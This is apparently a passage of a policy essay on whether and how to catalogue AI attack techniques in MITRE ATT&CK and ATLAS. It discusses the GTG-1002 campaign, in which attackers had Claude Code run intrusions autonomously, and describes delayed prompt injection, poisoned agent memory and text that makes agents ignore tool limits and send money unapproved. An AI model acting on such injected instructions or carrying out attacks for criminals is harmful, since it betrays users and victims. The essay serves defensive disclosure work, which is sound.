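The perfect fit can't show that ATT&CK has every technique it needs. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to map the techniques onto ATT&CK, and then looked for the kind of action that ATT&CK describes, so accounts that were hard to map may never have entered the study. The result still shows that a very large amount of AI-assisted crime consists of familiar actions.

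The argument for a gap relies heavily on one case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 and calls GTG-1002. The attackers connected ordinary security-testing tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and let the agent carry out much of the operation. Anthropic gave them the maximum risk score of 100. They used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk attackers used more than 30. Across all accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly related to the risk score (a correlation of 0.27, which would account for about 7% of the variation).

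The link between autonomy and the high risk score may be partly circular. The score includes how much the model contributed to the harm, and an attacker who hands an entire operation to an AI would presumably score high on that part. The campaign is still good evidence that a list of techniques leaves out something important, since the same 30 techniques could describe a much less worrying attack.

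#### A missing technique or a missing dimension?

Guru and colleagues describe the gap partly as one of missing identifiers, which suggests that MITRE should add techniques. But they also call orchestration "the dimension of AI-enabled uplift that a technique-frequency table cannot capture". If that is right, adding techniques won't help much.

The second description seems more accurate. Among other things, GTG-1002 logged in to other machines remotely over SSH, a technique that has an ATT&CK identifier. Unusually, an AI agent decided to do this and then chose the next step. The login may look the same to the victim whoever made the decision. Autonomy is therefore a property of how attackers carry out many techniques, and MITRE could record it in a separate field, for instance one showing whether a person chose each step, approved the steps, or only set the goal. ATLAS's maturity label is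 a loose precedent, because MITRE added it to every technique without creating new ones.

A technique called "autonomous orchestration" could also stop being informative quite soon. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the attackers in their study already misused Claude Code, and they expect more attackers to build systems that chain the stages together. If most intrusions eventually had this tag, it would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones, whereas a field with several levels would stay informative for longer.

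There is a reasonable case for giving multistep autonomous execution its own entry. Anthropic is developing separate detection signals for it, and a need for different detection is one of MITRE's reasons for creating an entry. The preparation might also deserve an entry. Connecting a set of hacking tools to an AI agent is a concrete action, and ATT&CK already covers preparation under "Develop Capabilities". In the study, 574 of the 832 attackers used that technique family, more than any other. A new sub-technique there would be easier to define than one for the agent's later decisions.

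In the opinion piece *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, Beckwith (2026) calls for detection based on behaviour as well as traditional indicators. This is consistent with the idea of a missing dimension, since a defender would have to look at how an attacker's actions fit together.

El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, replies that ATLAS already exists and is the catalogue that should evolve. ATLAS would suit attacks on Claude itself, such as tricks to get around its safeguards, but it suits GTG-1002's main operation less well, because the AI was the attacker's tool and the targets were governments and critical infrastructure. A company defending an ordinary network would look for that operation in ATT&CK.

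#### What changed by October

Part of the study was out of date when it appeared in June 2026. Anthropic had used version 18 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics, and found that defence evasion was the most common, used by 84.4% of the attackers. By June, MITRE had released version 19, which split that tactic and brought the total to 15. The observations are still useful, but anyone comparing them with the current catalogue has to remap some of them.

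MITRE's October release, version 20, was its first main release after Anthropic's report. It added a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A campaign entry is a fairly natural place to describe how attackers combined their techniques, so it may meet part of Anthropic's request without a new identifier for autonomy. The new prompt injection techniques that Rees lists are ways of manipulating an AI system, so they wouldn't describe what made GTG-1002 unusual.

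MITRE doesn't credit Anthropic as a contributor to version 20. The talks may still have influenced the release, or MITRE may have planned the changes before June. Four months is also a short time for a catalogue with two main releases a year, particularly if the right change is a new field that would affect hundreds of entries.

Because Anthropic runs the service that the attackers misused, it had records of real adversaries' activity, which is the kind of evidence that ATT&CK's maintainers ask for and that few academic teams could match. A university team that has only shown an attack in the laboratory might do well to share its method with a model provider, which can search its logs for signs that someone is already using the method.

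## What a catalogue entry gives defenders and attackers

Suppose ATLAS's maintainers add an entry for the birthday trick six months after the paper on it became public. Attackers and defenders could already read how the trick works. The entry is shorter than the paper and contains almost nothing new, so its effect depends mostly on who notices it and what people link to its ID number.

### Where the number ends up

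Much of the benefit for defenders is in record-keeping. Companies collect security records from many products, and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives those records a common format. According to documentation from Tenzir, a company that makes software for security data, the fields that describe an attack hold the tactic, technique and sub-technique from ATT&CK or ATLAS, the catalogue's version and, optionally, a mitigation. Dozens of kinds of record can include these fields, among them email activity, API calls and alerts from detection rules. An analyst who wants to know whether anyone has tried the birthday trick on the company can search all of them for the technique's ID.

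If a technique has no entry, the analyst can record only the tactic or the nearest listed technique. The nearest technique to the birthday trick is indirect prompt injection, and if analysts recorded it that way, nobody could later separate the delayed attacks from the ordinary ones.

A missing category can badly distort records. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a collection of vulnerability records whose revised categories did not include proof-of-concept code, so the software that gathered the records stored published exploit code as evidence of real attacks. This error accounted for 2,225 of the 5,620 records of exploitation. Correcting it reduced the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

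A technique's catalogue number can also help defenders find tests for it. Atomic Red Team is an open-source collection of small tests that imitate attackers' actions. According to *Contributing*, the project's guide for volunteers, a contributor puts each test in a folder named after an ATT&CK technique, and creates the folder if it doesn't exist. Tests for process injection (running code inside another program) are in atomics/T1055/T1055.yaml. Contributors are also asked to include clean-up commands that users can run repeatedly without errors, and links to pages that describe the attack.

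A similar collection organised by ATLAS number could hold a test for the birthday trick. A volunteer would write a page with the hidden sentence and a short conversation that mentions a birthday. A travel company could run the test on its booking assistant, label any new detection rule with the same number, and show an auditor the result. (Atomic Red Team itself uses ATT&CK's numbers, so an ATLAS entry wouldn't be enough to create a folder there.)

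People could do all of this without a catalogue by naming the folder after the paper, but they would probably choose different names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found 29 names across 376 papers for the suffix search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Some may be trivial variations, but anyone who searches for defences under one name could still miss work that uses another.

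### Listed but untested

An entry makes a test easier to organise, but somebody still has to write the test. Iyer and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked public benchmarks to see how much of the published research on attacking language models they cover.

They started with 932 papers and used a language model to extract every attack that works through a deployed model's input. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted into 507 types. They added 106 of these types for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned. They then placed the types in a grid with four rows for the attacker's aims: getting around safety rules, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting a service. The six columns are the defences that an attack gets around, such as input filters.

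Three benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. Adding three more benchmarks covers no further cells. None of the six benchmarks tests for service disruption, although one published attack of this kind made a model produce 46 times as much text, which makes the model more expensive to run. ATLAS has an entry for denial of service against AI systems, so a company that relied only on these six benchmarks would leave a listed attack untested.

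The 25% figure depends heavily on the counting method. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, coverage rises to about 80%, because the benchmarks test the areas that researchers study most. But the weighted figure overstates how many types the benchmarks test. HarmBench, for example, has 18 attack methods, while the four cells credited to it contain 364 types. The grid also credits two benchmarks with covering information theft through indirect injection, even though Iyer and colleagues list no attack types in that cell.

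The sorting is also imperfect, since a second language model that reclassified 200 attacks chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. The papers come from a single database with no published selection criteria, and companies' private tests may cover more than the public benchmarks do. The lack of any test for service disruption seems the most reliable finding, because it doesn't depend on how one weights the cells.

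Because the grid differs from ATLAS, the audit can't show what share of ATLAS entries go untested, but it does suggest why some would. Most jailbreak tests only need to judge whether an answer is harmful, while a test for service disruption has to measure text produced, time and cost, and specify how many requests the attacker can send. A catalogue number doesn't provide those measurements or the request limit.

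### New information and new attention

A catalogue entry that follows a paper by six months probably matters to attackers mostly because it draws attention to the technique. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Four of the types of hazard it describes are useful here.

| Type | Source of the risk | In the birthday trick | What the entry adds to the paper |
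|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data | The exact hidden sentence | Usually nothing, since an entry can omit it |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | An assistant can act on an instruction long after reading it | Little, except for attackers who don't read research |
| Attention hazard | Pointing out ideas or data that people already "know" | The trick is worth an attacker's time | Probably most of the added risk |
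| Template hazard | An example that others can imitate | A complete attack, laid out in order | Possibly some, if a case study accompanies the entry |

Bostrom argues that attention matters because there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for a good one. Pointing to the most potent ways shortens that search, even if all of them are already public. ATLAS's maturity filter does much the same, since both hospitals and criminals can use it to find the attacks that have worked in real incidents.

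The effect may still be small. ATLAS has well over a hundred techniques and sub-techniques, and a new one will get much less notice than a news story about the same attack. Leaving the technique out also creates an attention hazard, because criminals can learn from a gap note that companies testing only against ATLAS probably don't test for this attack. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable.

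### Where fixes are hard

Extra attention does less damage if the defenders who read the entry can protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this is often true for software flaws but less often for AI.

To assess how publication helps attackers, they ask who would have obtained the knowledge anyway and who can use it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. This zone is wide for the birthday trick, since finding it takes some understanding of assistants and copying it takes almost none.

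On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, fully removes the flaw, and reaches many users automatically. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building.

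They tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only security, so other benefits of open science could still justify publishing.

Their main concern was people who use AI to do harm, such as criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The argument applies less directly to attacks *on* AI systems, because a company can change its assistant for every user at once. But they also ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system, and prompt injection currently is. So their concern seems justified for techniques that nobody can do much about, and less so when a company can, for example, stop its assistant from sending email after reading an untrusted page.

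#### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to researchers who favoured openness in the 2019 debate over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. A University of Washington team had published Grover, a model that generates fake news. The team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own version, that defenders need to know the attack, and that secrecy gives little protection. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, said researchers need access to such tools to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws.

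Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the most capable attackers may not need the publication, but many others do. They add that defensive tools can also help attackers. Grover's team found that after its detector filtered out the fake articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them.

The argument that attackers could learn a technique anyway is much stronger for a catalogue entry than for the original paper, since the paper is already out. Shevlane and Dafoe would object to it even for a catalogue entry. They want researchers to disregard the existing literature and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. For catalogues, the question is whether maintainers should list every published technique, including those without a mitigation. The answer depends on how much listing increases attacks and how much it increases protection.

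### Do public exploits increase attacks?

The best data come from software, and they concern exploit code, which helps an attacker far more than a catalogue entry does.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* examined almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020, together with records from nearly 500 organisations. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, exploitation shifted an average of 98 days earlier.

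The institute found no support for two harmless explanations of that shift, that early code leads organisations to fix flaws sooner or that it helps defenders notice attacks sooner. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when the code came first and 53 when the patch did. The signatures that detect attacks also tended to appear faster when the patch came first.

Cyentia Institute says it ruled out all other explanations, which seems too strong. An attractive flaw draws both exploit writers and criminals, so published exploit code and attacks would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Researchers may also publish code early because attackers are already using the flaw. And Kenna Security, which commissioned the study, sells software for deciding what to patch first. The association is large enough that some of it is probably causal, but the 98 days can't be attributed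 to publication alone.

*Security* (2018), a paper on how much protection software needs, mentions an even larger change. Leyla Bilge and colleagues found that attacks rose about 100,000-fold after the disclosure of flaws that attackers had been using in secret. Secret attacks usually have few targets, so the starting point was very low.

The newest evidence is more reassuring. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave 13 large US firms early access to a model very good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared changes at these firms with those at Chinese firms, which couldn't use the model, and at 26 large firms elsewhere.

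Disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. Relative to the other 26, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number that attackers exploited within three months did not detectably change. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but they don't rule out a moderate rise. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return.

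If so, new catalogue entries may partly shift attacks from one technique to another instead of increasing the total number of attacks. This is less reassuring for the birthday trick, because copying a sentence uses hardly any of an attacker's capacity.

Serious attackers also seem unlikely to wait for a catalogue. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that the median gap between publication of an exploit and publication of the flaw's CVE record shrank from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the average time to exploitation fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. That overstates the change, because the data end on 1 July 2026 and a flaw published that year can't yet have a delay of several years. Even so, an entry that appears six months after the paper probably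 has little influence on the fastest attackers and is more likely to reach slower, less skilled ones.

There seems to be no comparable measurement for attacks on AI systems, even from 2025 or 2026. Iyer and colleagues found that the share of distinct attacks aimed at hijacking systems and tools grew from 5% in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026, but they counted attacks in research papers, not attacks on companies. A large model provider could make such a measurement by searching its logs for attempts before and after each monthly ATLAS release, and comparing newly listed techniques with published ones still waiting for an entry.

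### Weighing attention against protection

Without such data, a simple formula at least makes clear what would have to be true for an entry to help. It needs three numbers, each of which counts only what the entry changes on top of the paper and the private notifications:

- *a* is the share by which the entry raises attack attempts;
- *u* is the further share of exposed systems whose owners adopt a mitigation;
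- *r* is the share of losses that the mitigation removes on those systems.

Assume that all systems start with equal losses and that losses rise in proportion to attempts. The extra attempts multiply losses by 1 + a. A share u of systems now loses only 1 − r of what it otherwise would, and the remaining 1 − u is unprotected, so the average system loses u(1 − r) + (1 − u), which equals 1 − ur. The entry therefore multiplies expected loss by

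**(1 + a)(1 − ur)**

The entry helps if this product is below 1, which means that a < ur/(1 − ur).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the birthday trick costs each of 1,000 companies $1,000 a year. Because of the entry, 200 of them adopt a mitigation that halves their losses, so u is 0.2 and r is 0.5. If the rate of attack stayed the same, total losses would fall from $1,000,000 to $900,000. If the entry also raises attempts by 5%, the total is $945,000, which is still lower than without the entry. If it raises them by 20%, the total is $1,080,000, which is higher. The entry reduces total losses only if it raises attempts by less than about 11%.

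The limit changes quickly with the other two numbers, which are also invented:

| Further systems protected (u) | Losses removed (r) | Rise in attempts at which the entry stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Any share | 0% | 0% |

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument can be put in these terms. The value of r is small when no good fix exists, and u is small when a fix is hard to spread. In either case, even a slight rise in attacks makes the entry harmful. By this test, an entry with no known countermeasure, like three in the OpenClaw report, can at best be harmless.

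That is probably too harsh, because the formula leaves out defences that don't exist yet. Suppose the entry raises attempts by 5% and there is no mitigation in the first year, so the companies lose an extra $50,000. But the entry also prompts someone to work on a mitigation, which arrives in the second year instead of the third. Losses in the second year are then $945,000 instead of $1,000,000, a saving of $55,000, which is slightly more than the extra loss in the first year. The result would be better if attackers had lost interest by then, and worse if the mitigation would have arrived in the second year anyway.

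The formula also doesn't show how losses are distributed among companies. In the example with a 5% rise, total losses fall, but each of the 800 companies without the mitigation loses $1,050 instead of $1,000. These are likely to be smaller companies that don't follow ATLAS, and their losses would grow further if attackers who give up on protected systems turn to them, as they may. But the companies with the most to lose may adopt the mitigation first, and it would then prevent more damage than the formula predicts. The mitigation also costs money and may make the assistant less useful.

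### What a poor entry costs

A badly written entry can attract attackers without helping many defenders, so a rises while u hardly does.

Duplicate entries can cause this. If the birthday trick has two entries, some companies will record attacks under one and some under the other, so the trick will look rarer than it is. A company may also test one entry and leave the other on its list of gaps, or count the same test twice. Authors sometimes wrongly believe their attack is new. Iyer and colleagues identified 76 conflicting or suspicious claims of novelty, checked them by hand, and corrected 33 that were false.

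Duplication between catalogues is harder to prevent because nobody is in charge of all of them. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate taxonomy with 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Its identifier for direct prompt injection is AITech-1.1, although ATLAS already had one. The OCSF fields are for ATT&CK and ATLAS identifiers, so a company that uses Cisco's identifiers in its tests and OCSF in its logs has to map one set of identifiers to the other.

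Cisco's taxonomy includes things that ATLAS mostly leaves out, such as 25 categories of harmful content. But it is also partly marketing. In a table, Chang and colleagues compare their framework with those from MITRE, NIST, OWASP and industry on seven dimensions. They give Cisco's a "Yes" on all seven and no other framework more than one. In December 2025, ATLAS gets a "No" for multiple agents and tools, three months after its maintainers had added techniques about agents and their tools. A reader who relied on this table could easily report a gap that MITRE had already filled, at least in part.

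Vague entries can also hide gaps in a company's defences. In the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues, 60 of the 507 types each include ten or more distinct attacks, and one, for adversarial changes to images, includes 126. With a catalogue entry that broad, a company could test one attack, mark the entry as covered, and remain exposed to the other 125. An entry called "Delayed Manipulation" would also be too broad for the birthday trick, since it could mean a waiting instruction, a poisoned memory or a backdoor from training, each of which needs a different defence.

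Credit is a reasonable motive in itself. Red Canary, the security company behind Atomic Red Team, gives first-time contributors a T-shirt and presumably gets more tests that way. But when the reward depends on the number of new techniques, a team or company gains by splitting one attack into three or renaming an old one. Maintainers can limit this by applying MITRE's test for variants, which is whether defenders need different detection or prevention.

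## How to choose between a proposal, a gap note and a delay

Most teams with an uncatalogued attack have a paper to finish and a few developers to write to, and can spare perhaps a day for a catalogue. The seven questions below start with the one where a mistake is hardest to undo and run roughly to the easiest, so the first is about the developers.

### Seven questions

1. Does the attack work on live systems, and do their developers know? If it works and they don't know, the team shouldn't publish anything yet, not even a gap note. If the team has only attacked a model it trained itself, it can go straight to the next question.

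2. Will the paper be public anyway? If so, keeping the technique out of a catalogue hides little. MITRE ATLAS (2026), the catalogue's data file for July, even has a technique called "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis", in which adversaries read academic papers for the particulars of a successful attack and look for code that already carries it out. If the team has no paper planned, or can hold it back, the proposal might be the first publication of the attack and needs as much care as a paper.

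3. Which version of the catalogue did the team search, and which entry is nearest? If an existing entry fits, there is no gap, and the paper should simply cite that entry. It is easy to miss one by searching for a word. The birthday trick fits the "Triggered" sub-technique from September 2025, but it also fits "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions", which MITRE created that November for instructions that wait for a keyword or the next interaction. A search for "trigger" would not find the second.

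4. What evidence is there? Success against one model may only show a vulnerability in that model. If the attack also works on a system that someone else built, the team has much better grounds for calling it a technique. One extra test of this kind is probably worth more than another page of argument about novelty.

5. Does any mitigation work? If one does, the team has a good reason to propose an entry quickly and should say where the mitigation fails. In the same data file, MITRE recommends limits on how often people can query a model, but warns that these may not help against attacks that need few requests or use an offline model. If nothing works and the paper can wait, a detailed entry should wait too.

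6. Which catalogue admits that evidence? A laboratory result rules out ATT&CK but not ATLAS. In July 2026, for example, MITRE added "Runtime Response", in which a malicious tool returns text meant to steer the AI agent that called it, and labelled it Feasible.

7. How much detail does the entry need? Usually very little. The description of poisoned agent memory in MITRE ATLAS is under 100 words long and contains no working attack. The one for "LLM Response Rendering" includes a line of markup that shows how an image link can carry private data to an attacker's server. If defenders would need an example like that, the team should decide separately whether to include it.

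A proposal to ATLAS is a sensible default when the developers know about the attack, the paper will be public, no existing entry covers the attack, and it works on more than one system. If the evidence is weaker, a gap note is usually enough. If developers are still working on a change, or if nobody can yet protect users, the team should consider waiting.

### The case for only noting the gap

A careful researcher could give four reasons for stopping at a gap note, and they are not equally good.

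The best reason to write a gap note instead of a proposal is thin evidence. Once an attack has an entry, many companies may spend time testing for it, and that time is wasted if the attack depended on one model's quirks. The Feasible label helps readers set priorities, but it doesn't help if the original result was a mistake. A gap note lets other researchers repeat the experiment before anyone asks defenders to act on the result.

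The second reason is that the category may soon change. MITRE created "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" on 30 March 2026 and on 31 July added three sub-techniques for poisoned instructions, code and responses. A team that spent June writing a proposal for one of them might have wasted much of its work.

However, maintainers who are rearranging a category are probably also reading about it, so a short proposal might influence the result. Old references can also remain useful after a change. In its ATT&CK changelogs, MITRE distinguishes entries replaced by another entry from those dropped without a replacement. Before it split the defence evasion tactic in April 2026, MITRE explained its reasons in a blog post, and it published guidance for moving to the new tactics with the release. A proposal is therefore still worth sending while a category is changing, but it should be short.

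The third reason is that no mitigation exists, so an entry might help attackers more than defenders. This can be a good reason to delay the paper, but it is a much weaker reason to write a gap note instead of a proposal, because attackers can read the published paper either way.

Finally, authors can propose a technique even if they won't be able to maintain its entry after students graduate or a grant ends, because MITRE's staff maintain ATLAS. Dozens of its techniques share a modification date of 27 May 2026, which suggests that the staff edited them in bulk. The authors mainly need to answer questions while the maintainers consider the proposal. If the authors can't do that, a colleague or a company that works on the same problem could submit the proposal with them.

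### The case for proposing

The main argument for a proposal is that few defenders read the limitations sections of research papers. There seem to be no figures on this, but a hospital's security engineer, for example, probably doesn't read those sections regularly.

Defenders may also use ATLAS through software without reading the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter describe a "Knowledge Graph" that lets people query ATLAS and will supply information to a planned AI agent. They also describe ready-made attack scenarios, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. MITRE plans to integrate these scenarios into Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers. A technique could reach all of these once it is in ATLAS, but if it is described only in a paper, someone at MITRE would have to notice it first.

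A new technique can take a long time to enter a catalogue. The ATLAS entry on "Call Chains", the paths by which a model's output can reach a command that runs code, cites a paper from September 2023. MITRE created the entry on 30 March 2026, two and a half years later. The paper may never have been proposed to MITRE, and we can't infer the usual wait from one slow case. But that is a long time in AI, and a proposal might have shortened it.

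The other argument for proposing a name is that if the researchers don't, others will choose bad ones. A security company may name the attack after its own product, or a journalist may pick a name that suggests the wrong mechanism. This is a realistic worry, because Zou and colleagues' suffix search ended up with 29 names.

A catalogue doesn't fully solve the naming problem, since ATLAS has two entries that fit the birthday trick. The authors can do a lot themselves by using a plain, descriptive name in the abstract and throughout the paper. A proposal still helps because it gives people outside the research community a name to search for.

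Too many proposals would also be a problem. MITRE already gets so many for ATT&CK that it can't promise to answer each one. One proposal with a clear distinguishing feature is more useful than five speculative ones, so a team with five candidates should propose the best-supported one and list the other four in its paper.

On balance, the case for proposing a technique is stronger than the case for a gap note once the paper is public and the attack has worked on more than one system. Thin evidence is then a weak objection, and most of the other objections are reasons to write a shorter proposal or publish later.

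### The case for waiting

A delay helps users only if somebody uses the time. A developer might test a change, a coordinator might contact more companies, or the team might check whether the attack works elsewhere. Waiting for someone to eliminate prompt injection in general is a poor reason to delay, because that could take many years.

An embargo also protects fewer people than it seems to. Longpre and colleagues found that companies rarely pass on the reports they receive. If the team has told three developers, the customers of a fourth may therefore gain nothing from another month's delay. They stay exposed to anyone who finds the attack independently, and they don't know to take precautions.

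The team should therefore set an end date when the delay begins. It should also agree with the developers on what would end the delay early, such as signs that attackers already use the technique or another team publishing it. The team should extend the delay only for a specific reason, such as Developer B needing until 10 May to finish testing a filter. That the problem is still serious is not enough, because it may stay serious indefinitely.

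### Middle routes

A team doesn't have to choose between a full entry and a sentence in its paper. Four other routes are often better.

| Route | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A case study under an existing entry | The technique is already listed, but the team has stronger evidence or has shown it in a new setting | The variant gets no identifier of its own |
| A private word with the maintainers | The team can't tell whether it has a new technique or a variant | More people learn about the attack, and the maintainers may not reply |
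| An abstract entry without working details | Defenders can act on a general warning, while a complete example would mostly help attackers | Every company has to build its own test |
| A proposal timed to the end of the embargo | Developers need time, and the paper has a fixed date | The entry will probably appear some weeks after the paper |

A private inquiry can be as short as one question: "Would an attack that only takes effect when an agent condenses its memory belong under an existing entry?" This is enough to get a useful answer and contains nothing an attacker could copy. Before sending anything more sensitive, the team should ask who will be able to read it.

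### Four invented cases

The teams, companies, products and results in these cases are invented. The existing ATLAS entries are real and appear as they stood in July 2026.

#### One image classifier in a laboratory

A university team trains a classifier to recognise birds in photos. The team finds that a lamp flickering too fast for people to notice leaves faint stripes in the photos. With the right flicker, the classifier labels every bird a pigeon. The team has tested this on one classifier and one camera.

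No live system is exposed, and the paper will be public. The nearest ATLAS entries are "Evade AI Model" and "Craft Adversarial Data". The lamp might need a more specific entry, because a person inspecting the scene would see nothing wrong. MITRE already recommends comparing several kinds of sensor so that an attacker can't fool a system through just one, and that is a plausible mitigation here too.

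The evidence is too thin for a proposal, because the attack may depend on that particular camera. This team should write a gap note, and its first draft is the kind that many papers contain:

> As far as we know, existing frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS do not cover our attack. We leave a detailed mapping to future work.

A reader can't check this claim or act on it. "Existing frameworks" could mean two catalogues or ten, and the authors may have searched a two-year-old version. They also don't explain what makes the attack different.

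A useful gap note gives the catalogue and its version, the entries the authors checked, the feature that sets the attack apart, the level of evidence, the reason for not proposing an entry, and a contact who will still be there in a few years. The rewritten note takes six sentences (its future catalogue version, and what it claims about that version, are invented too):

> We searched MITRE ATLAS version 2027.02 on 1 March 2027 and found no entry for misleading a classifier with flicker that people cannot see. The nearest entries are Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) and Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), whose sub-techniques we also read. Our attack differs in how defenders can detect it, because the scene looks normal to a guard but a light sensor would register the flicker. We tested one classifier with one camera in our laboratory, which corresponds to "Feasible" in ATLAS. We have not proposed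 an entry because we do not know whether the attack works with other cameras. We welcome replications at our group's shared address on the first page and will propose an entry if the attack works on a second system.

The gap note by Kiribuchi and colleagues is better than the first draft because it names the missing attacks and includes a table of ATLAS numbers for the others. But it doesn't give the catalogue version, so readers have to guess it from old entry names that contain "ML" instead of "AI".

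Entry numbers are easy to get wrong, and giving each entry's name as well as its number lets readers spot mistakes. In the July data, the description of "Web Session Cookie" links to "Steal Web Session Cookie" as AML.T0103, but that number belongs to "Deploy AI Agent". The correct number is AML.T0113.

#### Agent memory in two shipped products

Two companies sell personal assistants that remember facts between conversations and regularly condense their notes to save space. A team finds that it can plant two harmless-looking notes through different web pages. When the assistant condenses them, they become a single instruction that affects every later conversation.

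The nearest entry is "Memory" (AML.T0080.000), the sub-technique for poisoned agent memory. The new attack differs in that a check on each note as the assistant saves it finds nothing, so the developer also has to check the condensed version of the notes.

Because the attack works on two products from different companies, the team has a good case for proposing a new sub-technique labelled Demonstrated. It has no evidence that real attackers have used the attack, which rules out ATT&CK. The team should report the attack first and submit the proposal when the embargo ends.

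| Date in 2027 | Day | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 0 | Reports the attack to both developers, includes several variants, and says it will publish on 12 April |
| 19 January | 7 | Has heard from the first developer but not the second, so it tries the second company's general security address and gets a reply the next day |
| 1 March | 48 | With both developers' agreement, asks ATLAS's maintainers whether they would prefer a new sub-technique or an addition to "Memory"; names no products |
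| 22 March | 69 | Tests the developers' changes. The first product now checks condensed notes, and the attack fails. The second blocks only the wording in the report, and a new wording works. The team tells the second developer the same day |
| 5 April | 83 | Searches the latest ATLAS release again and finishes the gap note, which mentions the coming proposal |
| 12 April | 90 | Publishes the paper, without the wording that still works on the second product, and submits the proposal with the paper as its reference |
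| 31 May | 139 | Starts checking the monthly releases for an entry, and adds its number to the online version of the paper if there is one |
| 1 September | 232 | Looks for reports of real attacks. If it finds any, it sends them to ATLAS's maintainers, and to ATT&CK's in time for the October release |

Submitting the proposal in March would have saved the team a few weeks, but ATLAS has monthly releases, so an entry might have appeared before 12 April and accidentally ended the embargo. Submitting early only makes sense if the maintainers agree in writing to hold the entry until the publication date.

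The schedule would have been harder to keep if the second developer had never replied. Suppose the team had taken the case to CERT/CC, which first wrote to the developer on 26 January. CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure period would have ended on 12 March, a month before the date the team had given the first developer. The team should agree on one date with everyone before it hands over the case.

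On 12 April, users of the second assistant are still exposed. The team gave that developer 90 days, including three weeks after the failed test, and the paper can include advice to switch off memory until there is a better fix. A short extension would be reasonable if the developer had a working fix and a release date. Without those, waiting would mainly keep users from learning how to protect themselves.

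If the maintainers prefer to extend "Memory", the team should accept. It can supply a sentence about condensed notes and a case study on the two products, and defenders will still find the attack when they look up poisoned memory.

#### A serious transferable attack with no known defence

A team discovers a way to arrange ordinary-looking text in a document so that AI agents ignore their instructions about which tools to use. It works on agents from five of the six developers tested. For example, an agent told never to send money without approval will send it anyway. The developers confirm the result, but none of their filters reliably catches the text, and retraining the models hardly helps.

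The team should notify all six developers, including the one whose agent resisted, as well as other large model providers and a coordinator. After that, the most important question is whether the paper has to come out soon. The team hasn't submitted it anywhere, so it can wait, and a delay here could prevent a lot of harm.

The team should use the first weeks to look for protection outside the model. Companies may be able to take the payment tool away from the agent, or make the payment software block any transfer that a person hasn't approved. Either change would prevent the worst outcome, although the model would still be vulnerable. If one of them works, "no known defence" is true only of the model, and companies can act on a public warning.

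In that case, after 90 days the team could publish a general warning that written instructions don't reliably stop agents from using a tool, and that companies should enforce such limits in software. On the same day, the team could propose an abstract ATLAS entry that includes the mitigation but omits the arrangement of text that makes the attack work. Reviewers and other researchers will want to see the method, so the team could show it privately to a few of them and publish it later.

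If nothing helps against the attack, the team should keep the details private for longer, but review that decision on a fixed date. The strongest objection is that criminals may find the attack anyway while most companies know nothing about it. That risk grows with time, especially when the attack works on so many agents and anyone can experiment with them. The team can still warn companies early about which kinds of agent are exposed, so that they can decide whether to keep using them for payments. Such a warning also gives criminals a hint, so the team should ask the developers how much it reveals before publishing it.

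A detailed gap note would be one of the worst options here. Attackers would learn how the technique works and that ATLAS doesn't list it, and most defenders would never see the note.

#### Behaviour in one company's private logs

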